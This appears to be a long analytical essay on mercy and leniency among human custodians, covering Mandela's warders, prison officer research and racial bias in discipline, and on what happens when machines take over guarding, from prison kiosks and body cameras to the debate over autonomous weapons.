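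The SS understood that its officers' private wants threatened its control. It arrested Göth in September 1944 on charges that included stealing property the SS regarded as its own. In April 1945 it shot Karl Koch, a former commandant of Buchenwald, after an SS court had convicted him of corruption and murder. The SS wanted officers who would kill when ordered to and keep none of the proceeds, and Schindler could not have bribed a commandant like that.

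## How staff kindness and leniency work

In 1980 Winnie Madikizela-Mandela offered Christo Brand, a young warder at the Robben Island prison off Cape Town, R200 to let her husband, Nelson Mandela, see their baby granddaughter for a few seconds. This was much more than Brand earned in a month. He refused the money, but then secretly put the baby in Mandela's arms. He seems to have received no money or easier shift in return.

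### Christo Brand and the baby on Robben Island

Political prisoners on the island could not see any child under 16, including the warders' children who lived there. *How Winnie Mandela unlocked a warder's heart*, an extract from the memoir of Brand, a warder, describes a visit for which Madikizela-Mandela arrived with a four-month-old girl hidden in her blanket. Brand made her leave the baby in the waiting room. During the visit Mandela pleaded to see the child, even from a distance. Brand and a warrant officer both refused, and Brand said he would lose his job if he agreed.

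After the visit, Brand told Mandela to stay in the booth. He went to the waiting room, refused the money, and asked to hold the baby, saying he had never held an African child. He then locked Madikizela-Mandela into her side of the booth and took her granddaughter round to Mandela, who held her, kissed her and wept. Brand took the baby back about 30 seconds later. Madikizela-Mandela left without knowing what had happened, and told the journalists waiting in Cape Town how cruel the warders had been. Brand had deceived her because he feared she would tell the press.

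Almost everything known about this episode comes from one witness, Brand. He has been consistent about the main events, which are the same in ABC News' *Person of the Week*, broadcast in 2010, before his memoir appeared. But Mike Nicol, who interviewed him for the Nelson Mandela Foundation, observes in *Nelson Mandela's Warders* that the details shift slightly with each telling. In the memoir, Mandela holds the baby for half a minute, but Brand told Nicol it was a few minutes. The memoir names the baby as Zoleka, while Expatica's *For guard, Mandela was both prisoner and father figure* names another granddaughter, Zaziwe. Zoleka's birth in April 1980 fits the date better. Brand told Nicol that Mandela never spoke of the episode, whereas Expatica has Mandela revealing it to parliament as president.

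Such accounts call for caution, because another of Mandela's warders, James Gregory, largely invented a friendship with him. Gregory's 1995 book describes long, intimate talks on Robben Island, but Mandela wrote that he had not known Gregory well there, and said privately that Gregory had "hallucinated" in many of his accounts. A guard whose prisoner becomes a hero has an incentive to remember himself as kind. Some of the kindness may also have been added by accident as the stories were retold. The Hindu reported that Brand smuggled in Mandela's favourite hair pomade, but Brand told Nicol that the prison's commanding officer sent him out to buy it after Mandela threatened to have the matter raised in Parliament.

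Brand was not generally a lenient warder. While working in the censor's office, he fed boxes of letters for Mandela's 1979 birthday into a boiler. He confiscated sweets that a lawyer had given Mandela, and he cut off visits at 30 minutes, sometimes before people had said goodbye. But he also let some prisoners spend half an hour reading letters that exceeded their quota. His candour about burning the letters makes the rest of his account somewhat easier to believe.

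### How sympathy grows

Brand had little reason to pity these prisoners at first. A close friend had died fighting on South Africa's border, and a sergeant told him the men in Mandela's section were terrorists. He expected tattooed killers but found polite, elderly men who studied and kept their cells clean. One of them, Andrew Mlangeni, surprised him by greeting him in Afrikaans, Brand's own language. When Brand first escorted Mandela to the visitors' centre, Mandela asked about his family, encouraged him to study and sent greetings to his parents. Brand thought it very strange that a prisoner would worry about him.

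The two men also had a rural childhood in common, and Brand recalled that they talked about gardening when they first met (Eppolito, 2014, *Story of Loyalty, Mutual Respect Published*). Brand was lonely on the island too. Older warders had whipped recruits and made them drink seawater on his first night, and the prison service repeatedly refused him a transfer. A guard who feels trapped can more easily imagine how a prisoner feels.

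Conversation and shared tasks seem to do more than daily proximity to make guards kind to prisoners. Jack Swart guarded Mandela and his fellow prisoners in the late 1960s and took little interest in them. On the night shift he patrolled their corridor without talking to them, as his orders required. Once, also on orders, he drove them to the quarry fast over the bumps. Two decades later he cooked for Mandela in the house where Mandela spent his last 14 months of imprisonment. Mandela insisted on sharing the washing-up, partly to ease any resentment Swart might feel at serving a prisoner. They joked about wine and brown rice, and Mandela came to call him a very good friend, though Swart described the work as a job. This was not a designed experiment, and South Africa had changed a good deal between the two periods.

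Experimental evidence also suggests that attending to a person's feelings changes how people see him. In 1997 the psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues had students listen to an interview with a man serving life for murder. They told some to imagine how he felt and others to stay objective. The students' opinions of murderers hardly changed at first. But when a researcher telephoned a week or two later, apparently for an unrelated survey, those who had imagined the man's feelings were more favourable towards murderers in general. Expressing sympathy on the telephone is much easier than risking one's job for a prisoner, so the experiment supports only the first part of what happened to Brand.

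### Attachment and withdrawal

Sympathy can also wear staff out. In *Asylums*, Goffman describes a cycle he thought was common among staff in total institutions. A staff member who keeps his distance can't see much of what inmates go through, so he has no reason to be wary of getting to know some of them. As he becomes fond of them, he begins to be hurt by their suffering and by their behavior, such as when an inmate he trusted lets him down. His fondness also threatens the distance his colleagues keep from inmates. He feels "burnt" and retreats into paperwork or committees. After some time away from inmates, he forgets why he was careful and may start the cycle again.

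Goffman based this on observation, chiefly at a large mental hospital in Washington, and did not measure how often it happened. Later research has found both halves of the cycle in prisons. *The construction of correctional officers*, based on fieldwork in a county jail and a women's prison, describes how everyday practices in the organisation encourage officers to withdraw and become suspicious. *'Hazardous on My Soul'* (Higgins, Smith and Swartz, 2024) found that prison work requires staff to suppress emotion, although they can also feel close to the people they guard. An officer who appears cold may therefore be hiding what he feels. Crawley's *Emotion and Performance* describes how officers manage the emotions they show throughout an ordinary day.

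Tait (2011), in *A typology of prison officer approaches to care*, offers a more detailed picture, drawn from research in a men's and a women's prison in England. She distinguishes five approaches:

| Approach | How the officer cares for prisoners |
|---|---|
| True carer | Forms close, supportive relationships and helps with emotional as well as practical problems |
| Limited carer | Is fair, friendly and helpful, but keeps emotional distance |
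| Old school | Takes traditional pride in looking after prisoners, mostly through practical help and a steady routine |
| Conflicted | Wants to help but also to correct, and may turn hostile when prisoners seem ungrateful |
| Damaged | Has withdrawn from prisoners after traumatic events or a lack of support |

The damaged officer resembles someone stuck at the withdrawn stage of Goffman's cycle. The conflicted officer offers help on conditions that the prisoner may not know about. The old-school officer may be easy to underrate. Crewe writes that some officers who look rather unsympathetic provide care "on the sly", by watching over people, setting limits and making sure the day runs as it should.

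The types describe how officers behave, which can change. Farkas (1995), who drew up another typology in the United States, found that the mix of types varied between prisons. EuroPris' *You have to be fluid* reports that officers in the Irish Prison Service moved between approaches as circumstances changed. In the same Irish study, Meade, Butler and Percy (2025) found that the average officer was very understanding of others, moderately burnt out and doubtful that the work achieved much. They surveyed only officers, and prisoners might have described the officers differently.

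### What kindness does for prisoners

A prisoner who gets a pillow is better off that night, even if it has no further effect. Researchers have also studied whether decent treatment reduces suicide and crime, mostly through observational comparisons of prisons or prisoners.

Katherine Auty and Alison Liebling (2020), in *Exploring the Relationship between Prison Social Climate and Reoffending*, compared prisoners' ratings of English and Welsh prisons with reoffending after release, and found that prisons rated more humane and just tended to have less reoffending. In 2005, Liebling, Tait and two colleagues studied twelve local prisons, which take people straight from court and have many suicides. Suicide rates were higher in the prisons with more distressed prisoners, and prisoners were less distressed where they felt safe and thought staff treated them fairly. In both studies the causes could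 run the other way, because officers may find it easier to be kind in a prison full of settled men, who would have been less likely to kill themselves or reoffend anyway.

Following individuals over time helps with this problem. Karin Beijersbergen and her colleagues surveyed Dutch prisoners early in their detention and tracked them afterward. Among 806 men, those who felt that staff treated them fairly later reported less misconduct and received fewer disciplinary reports, partly because they were less angry. In a second analysis, of 1,241 prisoners, those who felt fairly treated were slightly less likely to be convicted again within 18 months of release. The perception came before the misconduct, so the misconduct can't have caused it, but a man with a quick temper may both see officers as unfair and get into more trouble.

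An experiment could separate the effect of the officer's conduct from that of the prisoner's temper. The best-known one took place outside prison. In *A scalable empathic supervision intervention* (2021), Jason Okonofua and colleagues worked with 216 American probation and parole officers responsible for more than 20,000 people. Officers completed a short online exercise that encouraged them to consider the perspectives of the people they supervised and not to blame the whole group for what some had done. The researchers compared records from before and after the exercise, and for some of the officers they also compared the exercise with a control condition. Ten months later, officers who had done the exercise were less inclined to blame the whole group, and violations and returns to custody were 13% lower than in the control group.

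People may have behaved better because they trusted their officers more, or the officers may have reported fewer of the breaches they knew about, since a parole violation enters the records only if an officer decides to act on it. In the second case, the 13% would measure leniency. That leniency still matters a great deal to someone who would otherwise have gone back to jail, but the result would not show that it makes people safer. The effect is also large for such a brief exercise, so other researchers would need to repeat the exercise elsewhere before anyone could rely on the figure.

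A study of former psychiatric patients suggests that simple concern can prevent suicide. Jerome Motto and Alan Bostrom reported in 2001 on 843 people who had left hospital after a depressive or suicidal crisis and had refused further treatment. Over five years, the researchers sent about half of them, chosen at random, short letters saying they hoped the person was well and asking for nothing. Suicide was less common among those who got letters, most clearly in the first two years. Later trials of similar messages have had mixed results. None of Motto and Bostrom's patients was still locked up, and letters could not do other things a good officer does, such as notice a change in someone's mood or open a door.

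### Who receives leniency

Brand helped a famous, courteous man who reminded him of his own life. When he later guarded ordinary convicts at Pollsmoor prison, he faced belligerence and death threats. Sympathy that depends on identifying with a captive will tend to favour those the custodian finds easy to identify with.

Batson showed this directly in another experiment, published in 1995. Students heard about Sheri Summers, a fictitious girl with a fatal illness who was waiting for a drug that would make her remaining life more comfortable. They could move her up the list, ahead of children they had not heard speak who were needier or had waited longer. A third of the students told to stay objective moved her up, compared with nearly three-quarters of those told to imagine her feelings.

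Prison guards' sympathies can follow racial lines. *Race, Institutional Rule Breaking, and Disciplinary Response* (Poole and Regoli, 1980) compared what prisoners said they had done with what guards wrote down in official records. The medium-security prison, in the southern United States, had about 450 prisoners, all men, and 80 guards, 86% of whom were white. A random sample produced 182 usable questionnaires, 117 from black prisoners and 65 from white ones. Each man reported how often in the past month he had gambled, fought, stolen, destroyed property, disobeyed an order, possessed contraband or been somewhere he shouldn't.

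The men admitted to an average of 15.4 breaches each, but guards had reported them for an average of 0.24 in the same month, or about one report for every 64 breaches. The prison classed all seven kinds of breach as major offences. Guards can't have seen most of the breaches, but they must also have chosen not to report many that they did see, so nearly every prisoner benefited from some mixture of leniency and luck.

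Black and white prisoners admitted to about the same amount of rule-breaking, yet guards reported black prisoners more often. Among men of the same age, time served, past record and admitted behaviour, black prisoners received 0.18 more reports a month than white prisoners, a big difference given that the overall average was 0.24.

Past records then widened the gap. Each earlier report was associated with 0.153 more reports in the latest month, and black prisoners had 0.76 more earlier reports than white prisoners of the same age and time served. Multiplying the two gives about 0.12 more reports a month. If guards had been unfair when they wrote the earlier reports, black prisoners would keep getting more reports as a result. In separate calculations for each group, a past record clearly increased new reports for black prisoners, but its effect for white prisoners was too small to distinguish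 from chance.

The questionnaire left out vague offences such as disrespect, where guards have the most room for judgement and where the two groups might have behaved differently. Guards may also have watched white prisoners less closely, and so missed their offences rather than choosing to overlook them. The study is old and covers one prison, but the pattern has not disappeared. In 2022 New York State's inspector general reported that black prisoners had been 22% more likely than white ones to receive a misbehaviour report between 2015 and 2020. Those records can't show whether the two groups broke the rules equally often.

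Leniency can also depend on mood. The economists Ozkan Eren and Naci Mocan found that juvenile court judges in Louisiana between 1996 and 2012 imposed longer sentences in the week after the state's leading university football team unexpectedly lost, and that black defendants bore most of the increase. A prison officer's mood probably matters at least as much, because he doesn't have to give his decisions in public or defend them on appeal, as a judge must.

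### Kindness that serves the captor

The authorities can use trust between a guard and a prisoner. Brand, Mandela's warder, says that after Mandela moved to Pollsmoor in 1982, South Africa's intelligence service sometimes fitted him with a hidden microphone and gave him questions to ask. One was how Mandela would react if his wife found another man, and another was what he would say to a conditional release that President P. W. Botha wanted to offer. Brand says he always warned Mandela by showing him his ears, and Mandela then said what he wanted the government to hear. If Brand hadn't warned him, the government would have been interrogating Mandela through friendly conversations.

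Brand's kindness was sincere, but Mandela still had to hand back his granddaughter and return to his cell, and the state held him for almost ten more years. Decent warders arguably make an unjust prison easier to run, because prisoners cause less trouble and the staff feel better about their work. Scott's objection to discretion also applies, since Mandela had no right to anything Brand did for him.

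But Brand had no power to free anyone. If he had resigned in protest, his replacement might have been more like a colleague he remembered, Sergeant Fourie, who held back Madikizela-Mandela's letters as a practical joke. The kindness mattered to Mandela, who wrote in *Long Walk to Freedom* that men like Swart, Gregory and Brand had reinforced his belief in the humanity even of those who kept him behind bars, which he could say without thinking any better of the prison.

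### Would equal enforcement be better?

If guards in the prison Poole and Regoli studied had enforced every rule against everyone to prevent favouritism, they would have treated Black and white prisoners equally but left almost all of them worse off. Assuming all 450 men broke the rules as often as those in the sample, guards would have had to write about 6,900 reports a month instead of about 110.

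Applying the Robben Island rule about children more consistently would also have been wrong, because the rule itself was the problem. The fair remedy was to let every prisoner see his family. The government did something like this in May 1984, when it began to allow contact visits, so such a visit no longer depended on a warder being brave enough to break the rules. Gregory took Mandela to a room without a glass partition, where Mandela and his wife embraced.

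Better rules can provide much of the leniency that prisoners now get from individual officers, and distribute it more fairly. Managers can also compare which prisoners each officer reports and ask him to explain the differences. Officers will still need some discretion, because rules can't cover every case, such as a prisoner who has just heard that his mother has died. The difficulty is giving officers enough freedom to be kind to him without letting them reserve that kindness for people like themselves.

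### Muhsfeldt and the girl found alive

Pity may not change what a custodian does. In *The Drowned and the Saved* (1986), the Auschwitz survivor Primo Levi retells an episode recorded by Miklós Nyiszli, a prisoner doctor at the camp. The men of the Sonderkommando, prisoners whom the SS forced to empty the gas chambers and burn the dead, found a girl of about 16 still breathing among the bodies. They hid her, kept her warm and brought her broth, and Nyiszli revived her with an injection. These men handled thousands of corpses, but Levi notes that this girl had become a person to them.

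Then Erich Muhsfeldt, one of the SS men in charge of the crematoria, came in. Nyiszli explained what had happened and asked him to spare her. Muhsfeldt hesitated. He decided that an older woman might have had the sense to keep quiet about where she had been, but a girl of 16 would talk, so he had a subordinate kill her.

Levi did not think this moment excused Muhsfeldt, who took part in mass murder every day and added cruelties of his own. He thought the Polish court was right to sentence Muhsfeldt to death in 1947. But he took Muhsfeldt's hesitation as a sign that even he was not entirely cruel, and thought that in another time and place he would probably have behaved like an ordinary man. Levi concluded that pity and brutality can exist in the same person at the same moment, and that pity follows no logic. People may grieve for one girl whose face they can picture and feel little for the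 thousands who died beside her. Levi relied on Nyiszli, who could report what Muhsfeldt said but had to guess at what he felt.

Muhsfeldt had the power to let the girl live and seems to have felt some pity, but he would not accept the danger that she might talk. Brand accepted a much smaller one. To show mercy, a custodian has to notice one captive among many, understand what would be good or bad for that person, and be free to act on it. He must also count the captive's good as a reason in itself, strong enough to outweigh his orders, his convenience or some risk. Warmth often leads him to do so, though a guard who dislikes a prisoner may spare him out of religious duty or principle.

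## What happened where machines took over guards' tasks

Brand could put a baby in Mandela's arms because he controlled the doors to the visiting booth. Prisons have since given machines some of the tasks that bring guards and prisoners together, such as opening doors, taking orders for toothpaste and monitoring telephone calls. These machines offer some evidence of what prisoners gain and lose when they no longer have to deal with a guard, though they are poor models of a superintelligent custodian because they have no aims of their own.

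### How far automation has gone

Prisons have automated watching and listening much more than physical work. In 2017 the American company LeoTech began marketing Verus, which transcribes prisoners' phone calls and flags keywords for staff. Big prison phone companies now include similar monitoring in their ordinary service, according to The Marshall Project's *From Surveillance to Robot Guards* (August 2025). Lawsuits in several states accuse one of these companies, Securus, of recording confidential calls between prisoners and their lawyers. Securus has settled some of the lawsuits and denies recording such calls on purpose.

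Hong Kong's prison service has also tested video software that alerts staff when someone appears to be fighting or harming himself. Some jails in Colorado, Alabama and Arizona have begun using wearable devices to track vital signs such as heart rate. Such a device might have alerted staff before the man at Calhoun State Prison died of dehydration, but an officer would still have had to come and open the door.

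Other systems help staff make or record decisions. In July 2025 Britain's Ministry of Justice announced an "AI violence predictor", which uses information such as a prisoner's age and past involvement in violence. Arizona's prisons are moving towards using a program called Draft One to help write reports from body-camera recordings, according to Correctional News' *Body-Worn Cameras in Correctional Facilities Are Expanding Evidence Collection and Operational Uses* (2026).

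Robots that do a guard's physical work are still mostly plans. In 2012 South Korea prepared to test three patrol robots in Pohang, at a cost of $900,000. The Week's *South Korea's mood-sensing robotic prison guards* describes machines about five feet tall, with cameras and microphones to detect dangerous behaviour such as a suicide attempt. A prisoner could talk to an officer through the robot, but in an emergency the robot could only call for staff. More than a decade later Delinia Lewis, an associate warden at a women's prison in California, told The Marshall Project that she hoped robots would be delivering meals and medicine within ten years.

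A patent filing by the prison phone company Global Tel Link describes a robot that could use an electric shock weapon, rubber projectiles or gas on prisoners, either autonomously or under a person's control. The digital rights group EFF asked whether the company planned to build it, and the company declined to comment. The filing shows that the company is interested in the idea, but not that it has a working robot.

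### Self-service kiosks in British prisons

The clearest benefit to prisoners so far comes from self-service kiosks. In most British prisons, a prisoner who wanted shampoo or a place on a course had to ask an officer or fill in a form, and the answer could take days. Officers might handle more than a thousand paper slips a week for the prison shop alone. When a request went missing, prisoners sometimes accused officers of losing it deliberately. Kiosks on the wings let prisoners order goods, check their money, top up their phone credit and apply for courses themselves.

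In *The Effect of Digital Technology on Prisoner Behavior and Reoffending* (2017), McDougall, Pearson and colleagues studied 13 British prisons, most of them privately run, that had installed kiosks by 2014. The prisons installed them at different times, so the researchers could compare each prison before and after installation, and with others where nothing had changed that month. A new national policy is unlikely to explain the results, because it would have affected all the prisons at once. But the installation dates weren't random, and a prison might have made other improvements at the same time.

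Ten prisons had enough data for the main analysis of disciplinary proceedings. After allowing for the number of prisoners and trends over time, McDougall and colleagues found that proceedings fell significantly when the kiosks arrived. The effect then faded by about 4% a year.

The simple averages are less consistent. Of the nine prisons with figures from before and after, five had fewer proceedings afterwards and four had more. The monthly number per 100 prisoners fell from 60.5 to 37.2 at one prison and from 20.3 to 13.1 at another, but changed by less than two at the other seven. These averages ignore trends over time, but they suggest the benefit varied a good deal. Officers may also have let more offences pass.

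At seven of the prisons, the researchers compared people released before the kiosks arrived with people released afterwards. Reoffending within a year, adjusted for the prisoners' predicted risk, fell by 5.36 percentage points, compared with 0.78 points in similar prisons without kiosks. The prisons with kiosks started with more reoffending than predicted, so part of the fall might have happened without them.

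In one prison, 743 prisoners answered a survey four weeks after the kiosks were installed. About 55% said the kiosks gave them more control over their lives, and 8% said less. About a third thought relations with officers had improved, a tenth thought they had worsened, and most of the rest saw no difference. The 76 prisoners on one wing checked their account balances 1,604 times in a week, or about three times a day each, which is more often than most would have asked an officer.

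Later reviews have sometimes made the study sound stronger than it is. Corrective Services NSW's *Implementing digital technologies in prisons* credits the kiosks with helping more prisoners complete their programmes. The completion rate rose from about 88% to 94%, but only five prisons had usable figures and the rise could have been due to chance.

The study moderately supports the idea that prisoners benefit when they can get ordinary things without asking an officer. Prisoners using a kiosk don't have to be deferential or depend on an officer's mood or favouritism, but they also have no one to persuade. A kiosk would have given the same answer as the officer who told a prisoner he wasn't entitled to a pillow, whereas a kinder officer might have found him one. These prisons kept their officers, who could spend the time they saved on other work, so the study can't show what would happen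 if prisoners had only kiosks.

### Units run from a control booth

Prisoners in automated units can also have almost no human contact. California opened the Security Housing Unit at Pelican Bay State Prison in 1989. Officers in control booths opened the cell doors remotely, and prisoners spent more than 22 hours a day in windowless cells. They usually exercised alone in a walled yard while officers watched on camera.

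Craig Haney, a researcher in the Stanford experiment, interviewed 100 randomly chosen prisoners there in the early 1990s. He reported that 70% felt close to a nervous breakdown and 41% had hallucinations. He had not tested them before they arrived, so some may already have been ill.

Pelican Bay's remotely operated doors did not stop staff from abusing prisoners. Officers had fewer occasions to touch prisoners than in an ordinary prison, but they could still be extremely violent when they did. In *Madrid v. Gomez* (1995), a federal judge found a pattern of excessive force at the prison, including when officers dragged men from their cells. In 1992, staff had held Vaughn Dortch, a mentally ill prisoner, in scalding water until he was severely burned.

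Isolation harmed prisoners long before cell doors were automated, so its effects should not be blamed on the doors. From 1829 Eastern State Penitentiary in Philadelphia kept prisoners apart with ordinary locks and keys. In 1890 the US Supreme Court observed that many prisoners in early American experiments with solitary confinement had fallen into a stupor, while others had become violently insane or killed themselves. Researchers still dispute how much isolation harms a typical prisoner. A Colorado study published in 2010 followed prisoners in segregation for a year and found that they did not generally deteriorate more than prisoners elsewhere. Critics, including Haney, questioned the reliability of its questionnaires and comparison groups.

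Jails where prisoners live together offer better evidence of the effect of automation itself. In some American jails, an officer sits behind glass and works the doors remotely while prisoners mix in a shared room. In others, which use direct supervision, the officer spends the shift in the room with them. Richard Wener and Jay Farbstein compared the two kinds in the 1980s and generally found less violence and vandalism under direct supervision. Direct supervision jails also tended to have better furniture and to train staff differently, so the officer's presence may not explain the whole difference. But an officer in the room can calm an argument early, while one at a control panel may not notice it until it becomes a fight.

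### Cameras worn by guards

A body-worn camera records what a guard does but doesn't replace him. The best evidence on its effects in custody comes from a jail in Loudoun County, Virginia, which held an average of 222 people. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial of the Impact of Body-Worn Cameras*, Cunningham, Lawrence and colleagues (2023) divided the jail into 12 units. Each month for a year, they randomly picked six where deputies (the jail's officers) had to wear cameras.

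The jail recorded 97 incidents in which prisoners resisted deputies and deputies responded, usually with physical force. After adjusting for differences between the units, the researchers estimated that incidents were about 40% less frequent with cameras and that injuries to prisoners were 58% less frequent:

| | Without cameras | With cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents recorded | 62 | 35 |
| Estimated incidents per unit each month | 0.92 | 0.55 |
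| Estimated injuries to prisoners per unit each month | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Estimated share of incidents that injured a prisoner | 28.4% | 8.8% |
| Staff cost of investigating one incident | $536 | $1,959 |

The cameras clearly reduced physical force by deputies and active resistance by prisoners. They made no clear difference to aggressive resistance or to deputies' use of weapons, both of which were rare. Only 18 incidents injured anyone, and the jail described all the injuries as minor, so we can't tell from the trial whether cameras prevent serious beatings. The figures also depend on what deputies reported, so if cameras made it harder to leave an incident out, the real reduction may have been larger than the recorded one.

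It is unclear whose behaviour changed. When researchers watched footage from 13 incidents, they saw no clear sign that prisoners had noticed the cameras, so deputies may have been the ones being more careful. But the cameras may also have deterred some prisoners from fighting, which footage of fights would not show.

Deputies thought their relations with prisoners were somewhat worse during and after the trial than before it. Prisoners' views are unknown, because only 13 completed the survey and none of those released came forward for an interview. The cameras also gave staff more work, as lieutenants needed about 12 hours to investigate an incident with body-camera footage, compared with two hours without it.

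It is hard to generalise from one small jail. A much larger randomised trial of more than 2,000 police officers in Washington, D.C., found that cameras made no meaningful difference to complaints or the use of force. Prisons that introduce cameras often announce better results. Corrections1's *Md. prison assaults fall 34% in first month* reports Maryland officials' statement that assaults fell by 34% in the first month that officers across the state wore cameras. But there was no comparison group, and assaults can fall in one month for other reasons.

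Guards can also leave their cameras switched off, as some did when Robert Brooks was killed. *The Need for Body-Worn Cameras in Prisons* (2025), from CNA, the research organisation behind the Loudoun trial, recommends cameras that switch on automatically when an officer enters certain areas or draws a weapon. CNA was also evaluating cameras in five Minnesota prisons in early 2025. Even an automatic camera deters only guards who expect somebody to watch the footage and punish them for what it shows.

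### From guards' discretion to designers' choices

When a machine applies a rule in place of a guard, people still choose how it does so. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how computers moved such choices to different people in large public agencies. A "street-level" official deals with people directly and has discretion over their cases, as a prison officer does. When computers process the cases, that official may disappear, and the choices of system analysts and software designers then matter most. The paper's examples are Dutch agencies that handle student grants and traffic fines, where cases are much more alike than requests on a prison wing.

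In a hypothetical prison, electronic tags record when each prisoner returns to his cell, and software reports everyone who is late. If 90 men a week are more than two minutes late and 20 of them are more than five minutes late, a designer who sets the limit at five minutes instead of two spares 70 men a report. He may do it to save paperwork, and he never meets them. Black and white prisoners who are equally late get the same treatment, unlike those in the prison Poole and Regoli studied. But the software will report a man who had a good reason to be late, unless the designer has allowed for that reason or an officer can cancel the report.

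A designer can also make a system harsher for everyone at once. Since 2013, US immigration officers have used a computer program called the Risk Classification Assessment when deciding whether to detain people or release them while their cases continue. It estimates whether a person is likely to flee or endanger the public, and it used to recommend either detention or release. Reuters reported in 2018 that ICE had removed the release recommendation in 2017 to conform with President Trump's policies. Officers could still override the program and release people.

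ICE's New York office released about 47% of the people it classed as low-risk from 2013 to mid-2017, but only about 3% afterwards, according to civil liberties lawyers who sued the agency. The program was probably not the only cause, since officers were also under new political instructions and might have detained more people without it. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the office to resume deciding each case individually.

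ICE officials wanted more detention and changed the software to fit that goal. California's officials chose to isolate prisoners at Pelican Bay, and prison managers decided what people could order from a kiosk. In every case so far, humans, not the machines, have set the goals, and a court or a newspaper could identify them and demand a change.

### Rules for AI in prisons

The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2024)5* (2024) sets out non-binding principles for member states. Under these principles, prison services should use AI to assist staff, not to replace them. Professionals rather than software should make the decisions that follow from a risk assessment, and human review should be available for AI-based decisions that affect people's rights. AI must never intentionally cause physical or mental suffering, a rule that would be hard to reconcile with a robot that gives electric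 shocks.

The recommendation also protects face-to-face contact, including with medical staff, on the grounds that good relations with staff help prisoners change their behaviour. The UN's Office on Drugs and Crime and the International Committee of the Red Cross have commissioned a handbook on digitising criminal justice, which experts were still preparing in January 2026. One of those experts, the criminologist Victoria Knight, warns against a prison where people can reach services only through a phone or tablet, according to De Montfort University's *Digital transformation of prisons must remain human-centred warns DMU expert*.

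These rules rest on the assumption that people will remain in charge. In *Ethical and Organisational Aspects of the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier draft of the European recommendation with commentary, Klarin, Puolakka and Miró Llinares (2023) noted that most European prison services did not yet use AI. They wrote that humans must decide which tasks to give it, and set aside superintelligence as "beyond our remit".

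## The dispute over whether machines without feelings treat people better

Lawyers, philosophers and engineers have argued for more than a decade about autonomous weapons, which, once switched on, select and attack targets without human intervention. Supporters say these machines would lack the feelings that drive soldiers to commit atrocities, while opponents answer that they would also lack the feelings that hold soldiers back. The same question arises for prison guards, but people debating weapons have explored it much more fully.

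### Arkin's case for weapons without anger or fear

In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin begins with how badly people behave in war. Many of the causes he lists for war crimes also apply to guards who beat prisoners. Soldiers want revenge for dead comrades and call the enemy by degrading names. They may be young or badly trained, with weak leaders or unclear orders, and some enjoy the power to kill. Countries have tried to restrain soldiers through international law for about 150 years, yet atrocities continue, and Arkin thinks human biology is partly to blame.

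Designers can leave anger and fear out of a robot, and it has no need to protect itself. A soldier who meets a possibly armed stranger at night may shoot at once, because he could die if he waits. An army could send a robot closer and program it to fire only if the stranger fired first, because only a machine would be at risk. Arkin also hopes robots will avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. Such thinking may have contributed to the American warship *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

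Robots could also work alongside soldiers and report their crimes. Guards often keep quiet out of loyalty, but a robot wouldn't have that reason, because it doesn't need its comrades' friendship or protection.

Arkin's claims are fairly modest. His US Army-funded laboratory had tested only prototype software in simulation. He expects robots to follow the laws of war better than soldiers in narrow situations, "but not soon and not easily", and he supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards. Removing emotion would not remove every error. When researchers gave the language model GPT-4o simplified criminal cases, its judgements changed with the order of the evidence, a bias that can be explained without anger or fear.

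### Atrocities that commanders order

At a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2014, several supporters argued that robots, unlike soldiers, would never commit rape. The political scientist Charli Carpenter, who was there, replied on the blog Duck of Minerva that the International Criminal Court's definition of rape includes forced penetration with an object, which a machine could carry out without sexual desire.

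Carpenter's main objection was that states often order rape. Japan forced Korean women into sexual slavery during the Second World War, and the West Pakistani army ordered the rape of tens of thousands of women in what is now Bangladesh. She also cited research by Dara Cohen on 86 major civil wars between 1980 and 2009. State forces reportedly committed rape in 67 of them, including rape in detention in 85% of those 67.

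Cohen's figures count wars, so they can't show how many of the rapes commanders ordered. Soldiers who rape without orders are more like the prison staff who abuse women in their custody out of desire or a wish for power. A machine without such motives would not commit such abuse on its own initiative. The claim that robots don't rape is therefore plausible for abuse that nobody ordered, but false as a general rule.

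In *What's Wrong with the Idea that 'Robots don't Rape'?* (2015), Kristin Bergtora Sandvik and Kjersti Lohne of the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) argue that a soldier can refuse an illegal order to rape, whereas a robot cannot. In an earlier post, *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2015), they complained that the argument that robots won't rape helps manufacturers and lobbyists sell weapons. That may be a reason to distrust some of the people who make the argument, but it doesn't show whether robots would commit fewer rapes.

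Whether robots would reduce atrocities overall depends partly on who commands them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an army has 1,000 soldiers. Under a law-abiding commander, 20 of them commit an atrocity anyway, while 1,000 robots would commit none. Under a commander who orders atrocities, 800 soldiers obey and 200 refuse, but every robot obeys. If *p* is the chance of having the criminal commander, the expected number of atrocities is

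20(1 − *p*) + 800*p* with soldiers, and 1,000*p* with robots.

The robots do less harm only if *p* is below 1 in 11. But *p* may rise if commanders no longer have to worry that their troops will refuse orders or turn on them.

The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller writes in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that engineers might be able to build machines that refuse unlawful orders. Arkin has proposed storing the laws of war in a part of the robot's memory that nobody could change without two separate keys. If a commander ordered the robot to shoot someone it had identified as a civilian, it would then refuse, whereas many soldiers obey such orders. But the safeguard depends on who holds the keys, and a dictator who wants to shoot protesters could appoint both keyholders.

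### Heyns on dignity and the hope of mercy

Christof Heyns, who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, accepts much of Arkin's case. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, he calls soldiers' compliance with the laws of war "appallingly low" and says it would be a significant gain if technology could improve it. He first asks whether machines can choose targets lawfully. They would have to tell civilians from fighters and judge whether an attack would kill too many civilians for the military advantage it brings. He doubts that a program can make the second judgement reliably, but expects machines to improve.

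Somebody must also answer for an unlawful death, but a court can't usefully imprison a robot. Heyns admits that soldiers often escape punishment too, because the people who judge them are usually sympathetic fellow soldiers.

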